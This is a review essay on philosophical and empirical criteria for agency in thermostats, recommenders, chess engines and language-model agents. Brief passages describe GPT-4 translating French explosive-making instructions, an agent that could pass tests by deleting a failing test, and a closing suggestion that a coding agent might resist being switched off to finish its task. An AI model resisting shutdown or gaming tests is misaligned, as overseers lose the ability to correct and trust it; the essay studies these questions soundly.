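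Kenton and colleagues still have good reason to look at how a system was created, because the process can reveal what the system's behaviour is aimed at. They consider a proposal to stop recommenders from manipulating people's opinions by rewarding them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. If developers build that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and therefore the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the recommender may still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

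This sign of agency is weaker than it looks, because a film recommender would also update if its viewers' tastes changed through conversations with their neighbours. If it would have updated just as much when nobody saw its suggestions, it is following people's tastes without trying to steer them. The check that cuts off the effects of a choice could help test this, though it would be difficult to run on a real service.

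### A language-model agent with fixed weights

A language-model agent can adapt when its actions have different effects, even though its weights (the numbers set in training), like those of the frozen policy, usually stay fixed while it works. Suppose a coding agent reads in its instructions that the delete command, which used to move files to a recoverable folder, now erases them permanently. If the agent then starts copying files before deleting them, it has adapted to a change it knows about without being retrained.

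Whether the agent's policy changed when it read the notice depends on what "policy" means. It could mean the rule that maps everything the model has read to its next action, in which case the policy stayed the same and the notice was just another input. It could also mean how the agent handles files during this job, which did change. The second meaning is better for judging adaptation, because under the first, people would almost never count as adapting either. A sufficiently complete description of a person would also map their whole history to their next action, and reading a notice wouldn't change that map.

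MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, also treat learning from a prompt as adaptation. They use Dennett's ranking of agents, which rises from those that adapt by evolution to those that adapt by experience, by planning and finally by learning from others, and they place language models at the highest level.

This criterion does not easily exclude every thermostat. Some have a switch for "heat" and "cool", and if someone installs a cooling unit and flips the switch, the thermostat responds correctly. The designer foresaw that one change and built in the response, whereas a language-model agent can respond when told of changes that no programmer anticipated. MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, measured by how quickly and effectively a system adapts and to which changes, so the thermostat with a switch adapts a little and the language-model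 agent much more.

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents that work by typing commands into a computer adapt to changes. They took tasks that a model could solve, identified an assumption behind its solution, and made that assumption false while keeping the task solvable. For example, a folder that the agent expected to write to might become read-only. On one set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1 per cent before the change to 53.4 per cent after it.

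When Singh and colleagues' instructions described the change but not how to deal with it, the models recovered between 59 and 82 per cent of the lost performance. This result is more relevant to the causal definition, which concerns how a system responds to changes it knows about, and it supports counting these systems as agents. Without the description, models often noticed the change but did not adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80 per cent of their attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent.

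Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, put agents in a situation closer to the mouse's, where they had to discover a hidden rule linking actions to outcomes by testing cases they chose themselves. Partway through, the rule changed without warning. Another factor replaced one of the relevant ones, and the effect of a second factor reversed. The best of eight models, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 67 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100. Removing the change raised the average score by 6.2 points, so part of the difficulty was learning the original rule. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related failure in a grid puzzle, where some agents committed too early to a guess about how the puzzle worked and didn't revise it after a change.

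Agents can do much of this learning without changing their weights. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small model records of its earlier attempts at related tasks. With its weights frozen, its average success rate rose from 28.8 to 49.4 per cent. Adding reinforcement learning, which updated the weights, raised it only to 51.6 per cent. The environments did not change, so the experiment measured learning about an environment more than responding to a change in it. The records also led the model to skip checks on its current task, which could cause errors if the environment did change.

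A language-model agent learns about its tools through text, so it may respond more to a tool's description than to what the tool does. In *Semantic Context for Tool Orchestration* (2025), a model with descriptions of its tools started using a better one as soon as it became available, while a model that had only index numbers failed to adapt. But *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) reports that rewording a tool's description can alter an agent's choices even when the tool works as before. A fair test should therefore also change the wording alone and check that the agent's choices stay the same.

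### What the test leaves open

The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the mouse's diagram leaves out the cheese, the method will identify the mouse's position as its goal. The choice of variables can also change how many agents the method finds in the same system. Some reinforcement-learning programs have a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, and an actor, which follows the critic's advice. Kenton and colleagues find two agents when they model these parts separately and one when they merge them. The abstract of a later version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, says that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". This dependence on the choice of variables is one form of the wider argument that agency is relative to a frame.

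One of those assumptions is that agents always make the best choice available to them, which real agents don't do. A system that knows about a change but keeps repeating a failed command could be an incompetent agent or not an agent. A system that hasn't found out about a change may also look like the rock. The mouse needs repeated trials to learn that the cheese has moved, so an experimenter who stops after one trial will learn very little about the mouse.

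A system can also pass the test without choosing its own goals. A short program could use the two probabilities in the mouse's table to calculate the chance of success in each direction and pick the direction with the higher chance. Given new probabilities, the program would reverse its choice just as the mouse does, but it would still be optimising an objective that its programmer wrote. The program can't change that objective, whereas the viewer who took up Japanese silent films came to want different films even though the effects of watching them hadn't changed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that another layer, with mechanisms for the mechanisms, could model preferences about one's own preferences, but they don't develop it.

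## World models, planning and acting for reasons

A programmer could replace that short program with a table listing the better direction for every pair of probabilities it might receive. The table would give the same answers whenever the ice or the cheese changed, so no test of behaviour could tell the two apart. But the program works out what each move would lead to, while the table only stores the answers. Some philosophers think this difference matters because they want agency to explain behaviour and not just predict it, a requirement already present in Davidson's theory of action.

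### Learning what an action leads to

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that agency depends on how a system learned to behave as it does. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an action is behaviour controlled by thought. For example, when a bird sees red pellets, its visual system enters a certain state. Pecking in that state brings the bird something tasty, so it learns to peck whenever the state occurs. The state now causes pecking because it indicates red pellets, so Dretske counts it as a simple belief. A thermostat also has an internal state that indicates cold, but its designer connected that state to the heating, so no learning took place.

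Butlin thinks Dretske's theory is too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to output "panda" whenever an internal pattern indicating pandas occurs, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. AlexNet and the film recommender were both trained by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. If the recommender misjudges a film, it receives the viewer's actual rating as feedback, and the mistake doesn't affect which film comes next.

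A reinforcement learner gets a reward instead of the correct answer, and its choices affect the situations it faces later. Butlin's main example is Q-learning, the method behind a program that learned to play Atari games as well as people do. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, it adjusts that estimate in the direction of an error:

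error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

In a simple game, a player can either take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the round, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a treasure worth 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error. The first time the program goes through the door, its estimate for opening the door stays at zero, but its estimate for taking the treasure rises to 5. The second time, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so the door now has the higher estimate.

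On what Butlin calls the instrumental view, an entity is an agent if and only if it learned to choose its outputs through a process sensitive to their instrumental value, meaning their contribution to later rewards. Q-learning is sensitive to instrumental value because it passes credit for a reward back to the earlier outputs that led to it.

Other reinforcement learners build a model of what each action leads to and search forward through it before they act. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that it is reasonable to describe these systems as acting for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts. The Q-learner opens the door because opening it led to a reward before, whereas the forward searcher opens it because its model has a treasure on the other side. If the treasure disappears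 and the model registers this, the forward searcher can take the coin straight away, but the Q-learner has to go through the door and find nothing a few times before it switches to the coin.

### What Butlin's argument assumes

The instrumental view makes agency depend on a system's history. If a system were trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's every move, Butlin would deny that the copy is an agent, because its own training used no feedback about what the moves led to. A policy that learned by reinforcement and then stopped learning remains an agent, although Kenton and colleagues' test would exclude it. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. Many people will find that hard to believe of a replica that behaves like an ordinary person.

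Requiring an agent to have learned also gives an odd result for chess engines. An engine with built-in rules and hand-written scoring doesn't count as an agent, even though it plans further ahead than any person, while an engine that learned its scoring by playing against itself does. Dennett objected to Dretske that evolution or design might play the same role as learning. Butlin replies that thermostats and some plants would then count as agents, and that an agent should have some independence from what its designer knew. He admits, however, that the learning requirement needs more defence.

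The argument also assumes that learning from rewards gives a system goals. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* warns against inferring this from the word "agent", which researchers were already using for policies by 1995, long before modern neural networks. The essay treats reinforcement learning's success in games and robotics as only weak evidence. Butlin gives an argument that doesn't rest on the word, but it shows that a system has goals only in the modest sense that reward shaped its behaviour.

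The step from forward search to acting for reasons is the most disputed. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, in which a system combines the value of outcomes with information about which actions produce them. Parts of the brain that control movement may do this too, without the person having access to the calculation. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or reject them. This would be too strict as a minimum requirement, because a two-year-old who drags a chair to a shelf to reach the biscuits surely has a reason for doing so. Dung leaves open whether a system could have reasons of its own in less sophisticated ways.

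On Butlin's view, a language model that has only learned to predict the next word isn't an agent, because its outputs in training had no effect on its later inputs. Language-model agents usually qualify because they have also been trained by reinforcement learning on longer tasks, where, for example, an early edit to a program affects the error messages the model sees later. RLHF on single replies is harder to classify. If the whole reply counts as one output, it has no later effects that the model could learn to exploit, but if each word counts as an output, the earlier words change the situation for the later ones.

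### The world model in a capable agent's policy

Butlin's forward searchers have a world model because somebody designed them to build one. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve enough different goals must have one, regardless of its design or how it learned.

The theorem concerns a finite environment that the agent can observe fully, in which every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, a condition known as bounded regret. With δ = 0.1, if the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

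Let P be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to some next state. Anyone who knows the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate P̂, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

When the mouse on the ice sets off to the right, it ends up there with probability 0.75. If it could handle goals with 101 sub-goals at δ = 0.1, an observer could estimate this probability from its policy to within 0.065. With 1,001 sub-goals, the maximum error falls to 0.02.

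The proof works by offering the agent pairs of goals and seeing which it pursues. Suppose the mouse has to set off to the right ten times, returning to the middle square after each attempt. One goal is to land on the right more than r times, and the other is to land there r times or fewer. The chance of more than seven successes is 0.53, so at r = 7 a perfect agent goes for "more than seven". The chance of more than eight is only 0.24, so at r = 8 it switches to "eight or fewer". An observer who sees this switch can work out that the probability of landing on the right in each attempt is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With a hundred attempts, the range would shrink to about 0.744 to 0.754. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which widens the range.

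Agents that optimise only for the next step are an exception. They can choose perfectly by identifying the action most likely to work, without estimating how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that these agents' policies can't be used to put useful bounds on those probabilities. But in an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average at long ones.

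Richens and colleagues state that the theorem proves the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof relies only on the agent's behaviour, so an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy it. The theorem therefore can't show that a capable system acts for reasons in Butlin's sense. It also doesn't directly cover a coding agent, which sees only part of its environment, a few files at a time.

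### Intended effects and side effects

If a system chooses actions for their results, it should be possible to say which results it intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention counterfactually: an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

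In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Say the payout is £20,000 and the garage is worth £8,000 to him, so the fire leaves him £12,000 better off. If he were certain to get the payout anyway, he would be £20,000 better off leaving the garage alone, so he would have no reason to burn it. He therefore intended to get the payout. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain £12,000 by burning the garage, so he would still do it. The destruction of the car was therefore a side effect, even if he foresaw it.

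People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Someone might give to charity to help others, impress friends and pay less tax, but keep the money if only one of these reasons applied. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make an alternative action just as good.

This definition relies on what the agent believes and values, which is hard to observe in a machine. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. The two versions agree if the system always makes the best choice available and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. The basic film recommender would produce the same list even if viewers were certain to watch whatever it recommended, so it doesn't intend them to watch the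 films.

One test of what a system intends uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Researchers trained a system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the system, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for running there. A system trained with coins in many places changed course. Both systems were rewarded for getting the coin during training, so the reward alone doesn't show what a system intends.

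GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, also passed some of these tests. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for emergency help. When told that an ambulance was already on its way, it advised taking the aspirin. But it also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. It seems far more likely that the added sentence drew the model's attention to what the text was about. Telling a language model about an outcome also changes the text it responds to, so a change in behaviour may have nothing to do with the outcome.

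### A language model and a useless key

Grids make it easier to change a situation without changing much of the text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, another OpenAI model, could find its way to a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The model chose the best move less often on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on familiar layouts.

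In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left a now useless key in the grid. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up this key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grid without a key.

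Removing the door reduced the pickup rate from 100 to 17 per cent, which shouldn't have happened if the model had simply been drawn to keys. Ward and colleagues' test would predict this drop for a system that fetches the key to get through the door. To explain the remaining 17 per cent, Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Even a slight attraction to keys could explain the preference for the path with the key, because that path was no longer than the other. The model was probably pursuing the goal and also responding to a cue unrelated to it. People also respond to unrelated cues while pursuing a goal, as when someone hurrying to catch a train slows down outside a bakery.

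Arghal and colleagues examined what the model represented by training probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. One probe predicted whether each square of the grid contained a wall, open floor, the goal or the model itself. The resulting map was coarse, with about 70 per cent of predictions correct. The most likely positions it gave for the goal and the model were on average less than two squares out, but it was less reliable about walls.

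On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best available on the map the probe recovered. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were correct on the recovered map, like the errors of a driver sensibly following an outdated road map. However, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the recovered map. The fit to the recovered map improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the goal and the model, but this also makes any move more likely to count as correct.

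Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once from the model's internal activity. Before the model had written out any reasoning, the probe got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time (against 25 per cent by chance) and the first five all right 7.3 per cent of the time (against 0.1 per cent). After the model had reasoned, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5 per cent, but the map and sequences of five or more moves became harder to recover. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's internal activity from the wider layout towards the next step.

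A probe can find information that the model never uses. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to represent the goal or the model as being somewhere else, its moves changed only if they altered every layer together. Altering one layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the map and the plan cause the moves, though it gives better evidence of something like planning inside the model than the world-model theorem does.

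### Separating ability from effort

A model may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) separates these causes by measuring goal-directedness relative to capability, meaning how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a given goal. For example, a coding agent might find the right file 90 per cent of the time and repair it 80 per cent of the time when given each task separately. It should then manage both about 72 per cent of the time. If it manages only 50 per cent, it isn't making full use of its abilities. However, combining two skills may itself be a skill, so some of the shortfall could still be a lack of ability.

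Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested were not fully goal-directed. This isn't always a defect, since many ethical principles forbid certain means even when they would work. An agent that refuses to delete a failing test may finish fewer tasks than one that will use any means. The behavioural measures of goal-directedness described earlier can't easily distinguish such restraint from a defect, because a weak system that tries hard and a strong one that hardly tries may act the same way.

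### Agency profiles

With so many properties in play, Dung proposes to stop asking whether a system is an agent and to describe its profile on five dimensions. Goal-directedness ranges from reliably seeking certain states to calculating which action will bring them about. Autonomy covers starting to act without a prompt and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a person stepping in. Planning is the ability to pursue long-term aims using learned knowledge of what leads to what, and intentionality is acting for reasons in Dung's demanding sense. Applied to the four test cases, the criteria give roughly these profiles:

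| | Thermostat | Film recommender | Chess engine | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Doubtful | High: compares outcomes of moves | Fairly high, but cues distract it |
| Autonomy | Runs unprompted but never learns | Learns but waits for a viewer | Waits for its turn; some engines learn | Needs a request, then works and adapts alone |
| Efficacy | High, within one room | None: the viewer has to act | Low: moves pieces on a virtual board | Moderate to high, depending on its tools |
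| Planning | None | None | Extensive, but counts only if learned | Learned, over many steps |
| Intentionality | None | None | None | Disputed |

The thermostat has more efficacy than the chess engine because it heats a real room. Dung ranks one system above another overall only if the first scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so neither counts as more of an agent. That seems better than ranking them on a single scale.

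Applying the dimensions to the film recommender still requires judgement. Dung denies that a pocket calculator has goals, because it does not keep seeking or maintaining any state, and the same seems true of a basic recommender. But Dung also attributes the goal of accurate text prediction to language models, and it is hard to see why accurate rating prediction should be different. The classification matters because Dung requires minimal goal-directedness for a score on any of the other dimensions.

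Dung suggests looking for evidence of intentionality in a system's explicit reasoning together with its internal representations. A coding agent can write that it is copying some files because it won't be able to recover them later, and can drop this reason if the user corrects it. That looks like reflection, but the written reason might not have caused the copying, which is the problem Davidson raised about Larry and the cream soda.

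*Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper (Chai and Railton, 2025, updated July 2026), instead uses seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Chai and Railton place a motion-sensitive light switch near the bottom. They place a sponge larva higher because it swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, although it can't plan. They see little reason to deny that the larva, or a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, is an agent, as long as people remember its limits.

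Chai and Railton also describe an AI agent that has learned which films and showing times someone prefers. When that person asks for a cinema ticket, the agent checks the listings, reads reviews and buys one. Like the film recommender, it predicts a preference, but it does so as one step in a plan. The person still made the decision to go to the cinema, and Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the end goals of such agents, leaving the agents free to choose only the sub-goals and the means.

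## Whether agency needs self-maintenance, and whether it depends on the observer

The sponge larva may die if it settles in a bad spot, but the ticket-buying agent loses nothing if it books the wrong film. Some biologists and philosophers think agency depends on this difference. On their view, a system has goals of its own only if its continued existence depends on what it does.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for being an agent. A system must define its own boundary, be the source of its activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms.

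A desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think most robots are similar, since bolts hold the parts together and a designer judges whether the whole works. A living cell, by contrast, makes its own boundary. Its chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions going by holding their ingredients together. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on.

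Being the source of an activity is harder to define. It can't just mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, since a diver and someone who has fallen off the same cliff move in much the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead for moments when a system changes the terms of its interaction with its surroundings:

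dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), over a limited period

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, but the equation for p breaks the symmetry because p is the part of Q that the system can change and the environment typically doesn't. The diver changes p by pushing off from the rock, and gravity then makes the diver fall.

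Norms are needed because Parkinson's tremors also start in the person's body but aren't actions. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, it changes direction by altering how its flagella (whip-like threads) rotate, and this keeps its metabolism running. Running out of sugar is a failure for the bacterium whether or not anybody is watching, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of motion.

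Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. They require a network of processes in which each one depends on another, helps to sustain another, and would run down in isolation. Habits or patterns of brain activity might form such a network. Including these networks is important because much of what people do, such as watching films, has little to do with survival, but it also makes it harder to rule out machines as agents.

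### The four cases

Applied to the four test cases, the conditions give roughly these results:

| | Defines its own boundary | Is the source of its activity | Has its own norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: a factory made it | Partly: it switches the heating | No: the householder picks the temperature |
| Film recommender | No | Hardly: it waits for a viewer | No: its training rewards accurate predictions |
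| Chess engine | No | Partly: it chooses moves when its turn comes | No: losing costs it nothing |
| Language-model agent | No: a company builds and runs it | Largely, once it has a request | No: users and developers supply them |

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about language models such as ChatGPT, which it describes as a "library-that-talks". It finds that a language model doesn't produce itself, isn't directly affected by its own activity, doesn't generate its own goals, and is only partly the source of its interactions. Running the model in a loop with tools helps only with the last problem, since the model can then work for hours after a single request.

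The conditions separate a bacterium from all four machines but barely distinguish the machines from one another. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude any system that only optimises a function fixed from outside, however well it plans or adapts. The agency profiles are more useful for comparing a coding agent with a thermostat.

### Whether an algorithm could ever qualify

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) argues that no algorithm can be an agent in the biological sense, even if it controls a robot. A cell's enzymes take part in the reactions that produce them, so the cell constantly rebuilds the machinery that keeps it alive. Staying alive is therefore a goal nobody gave it. An algorithm's goals always come from outside, even a goal as broad as completing text. An algorithm also doesn't have to do anything to persist, since someone can store it and reload it later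 without affecting how well it works.

Jaeger adds that cells, unlike computers, don't separate software from hardware. DNA carries the instructions for making the enzymes that read DNA, as if a program also manufactured its own processor. An organism also has to work out which features of its surroundings matter, whereas an algorithm needs somebody to define the problem first. If another algorithm defined it, somebody would have to define that algorithm's problem too. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) traces the organism's ability to avoid this regress to its mortality, on the grounds that nothing can be relevant to a being that doesn't want anything.

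This argument's claims about ability have not held up well. Jaeger lists common sense and handling ambiguity among the things algorithms can't do. Yet Barandiaran and Almendros, who agree that language models aren't autonomous agents, report that leading models match or beat people on many tests of common sense. An agent asked to "sort out dinner for six on Friday" has to decide what matters, and can do so without caring about the dinner. It is competent even if it learned what is relevant from text written by people who did care about such things.

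The claim about goals is harder to test. One reply is that it describes life rather than agency. A hunger striker's goal works against the body's upkeep, yet the striker is clearly acting for their own reasons. Barandiaran and colleagues could say that the striker is maintaining a commitment or an identity instead of a metabolism. That may be right, but self-maintenance would then have much less to do with cells.

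*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) offers some psychological evidence against the biological view. People's sense of agency is strongest when they can choose between actions with different outcomes, which suggests that this sense comes from comparing alternatives and not from self-maintenance alone. However, this evidence is about feeling like an agent, which isn't the same as being one. All the participants were living people, so the experiments couldn't show whether comparing alternatives would be enough without life.

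Another reply is that engineers could build a system that maintains itself. Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-producing processes, but points out that such a simulation runs on hardware it didn't make. To overcome this limitation, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals, which would require a new kind of computing and much more adaptable materials. Jaeger thinks artificial general intelligence, if it is ever achieved, will come from a biology laboratory.

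The definition in *Defining Agency* may be easier to satisfy. Suppose a language-model agent earns money by repairing programs, uses it to rent the computers it runs on, and takes more work when its balance is low. If either the work or the computers stopped, the other would too, and running out of money would be bad for the agent itself. A developer set this up, but that needn't rule out agency, since evolution set up the bacterium, which didn't choose to seek sugar either. Jaeger would still exclude the agent because people made its computers. That seems too strict, since organisms also depend on things they didn't make, though no organism gets its whole body ready-made.

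A lack of intrinsic goals is only limited evidence for forecasting how an AI system will behave. Jaeger considers it extremely unlikely that an AI system will run free of human control, partly because such systems lack intrinsic goals. But a chess engine defends its king because its objective penalises defeat, even though losing does it no harm. A coding agent might likewise resist being switched off if that would leave its task unfinished.

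### Four choices an observer has to make

If a cell defines its own boundary and norms, an observer only has to discover them. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from the same conditions but separate having a goal from adapting to pursue it, which gives four conditions. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a prior choice, and they call a set of such choices a reference frame.

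An observer first has to choose a boundary. When someone feels their way with a stick, the stick could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. With a language-model agent, the boundary could enclose only the model, or also its tools and saved notes. The observer then has to choose causal variables to decide whether the system is the source of its actions. The choice of variables also affects the result of Kenton and colleagues' test. Whether the system adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count, as it did for the coding agent with fixed weights.

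The observer must also decide what counts as a meaningful goal. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees. It can be described as having the goal of doing so, just as a rock can be described as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because no action does better than any other. An observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.

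Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that a cell's network of processes gives it a boundary no matter what anyone chooses. This is a strong reply about boundaries, but they concede that the modeller often has to choose what counts as changing the terms of an interaction and what is just part of it. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to future work.

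### The mouse and the black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that neither behavioural tests nor tests of a system's internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. It returns to the earlier example of the mouse and its cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse will fall in no matter which way it moves, so its behaviour can't show whether it wants to reach the black hole or is wandering at random. Even with ordinary cheese, the mouse might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop feeling hungry.

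A second mouse makes the problem harder because each mouse's best choice now depends on the other's. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculations quickly become impractical.

Examining the mouse's internal mechanisms may not reveal its goal, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. The mouse might also be searching for "something yellow" without representing cheese at all. To test whether goals can be recognised from a network's weights, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance.

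That result is fairly weak, because a classifier that can't read raw weights might still read the activity they produce, as Arghal and colleagues' probes partly did. The questions about cheese are also less damaging than they seem, because an experimenter can swap the cheese for a different piece, or feed the mouse first, and see how the mouse responds. No finite set of experiments will rule out every possible goal, but scientists in most fields face the same problem with their theories.

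Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions clearly. They recommend simulating many agents together and watching for features such as persistence, without trying to detect particular goals. But a system has to persist in something, so the researcher still has to decide which behaviours count as the same pursuit.

### Relative without being arbitrary

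Agency could be relative to a frame and still be objective, as velocity is. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h, their velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Each figure is correct only relative to its frame, but neither is a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard say that a measurement of goal-directedness reveals only a relation between a system and a modelling framework, but that relation could be objective too.

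Nobody has a rule for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another, as physicists do for velocity. Physicists can convert a velocity by adding or subtracting, and they know which quantities stay the same, such as the difference between two passengers' velocities. Until someone finds a comparable rule for agency, researchers can at least compare systems within the same frame. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) does this. Its definition of an agent depends on choices such as what counts as outside the system and how far ahead the observer looks, but the paper denies that this is an "arbitrary observer effect" because it compares systems under matched choices.

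Some frames may also be better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest selecting frames by their power to predict or explain, though they leave open whether that principle is defensible. It works well for the broken thermostat if the observer finds out what is broken. If only the dial is stuck, the thermostat will still heat the room more when someone opens a window, as we would expect if its goal is 20 degrees. If the sensor is dead and the heating runs at a fixed rate that usually produces 20 degrees, the room will get cold when the window is opened, and the mechanical description predicts better. Similarly, an observer who leaves a coding agent's saved notes outside the agent's boundary can't explain why the agent resumes yesterday's repair without being asked.

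The best frame still depends on what the observer wants to predict, since an engineer tracing a fault needs different variables from a householder who wants to know whether the room will be warm. But once the observer has chosen what to predict and over what range of situations, which frame predicts better is a matter of fact.

### Looking past behaviour

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that agency is frame-dependent, arguing that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective. It also cautions against inferring agency from behaviour, since very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. It proposes a necessary condition for agency based on how a system transforms information.

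Their Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory. Class II systems have a memory but transform information by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes as a result of the system's own activity:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

Here I is the input, R is the response, ε is random noise, and T is the rule that turns input into response. G updates T after each response. Only Class III systems can be agents, but belonging to Class III isn't enough to make a system an agent.

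Kagan and colleagues simulated an example of each class. For Class II they used a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has already received. When they varied the voltage regularly, a graph of current against voltage kept retracing the same loop. For Class III they added a slow adjustment based on the component's recent activity, and the loop gradually shifted.

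Kagan and colleagues use a thermostat as their Class I example, but the test-case thermostat belongs in Class II because it has a memory. It switches on and off at different temperatures, and between the two its output depends on whether it was already heating. They list on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also work by switching fully on or off, in Class II. Neither class qualifies for agency, so the thermostat fails either way.

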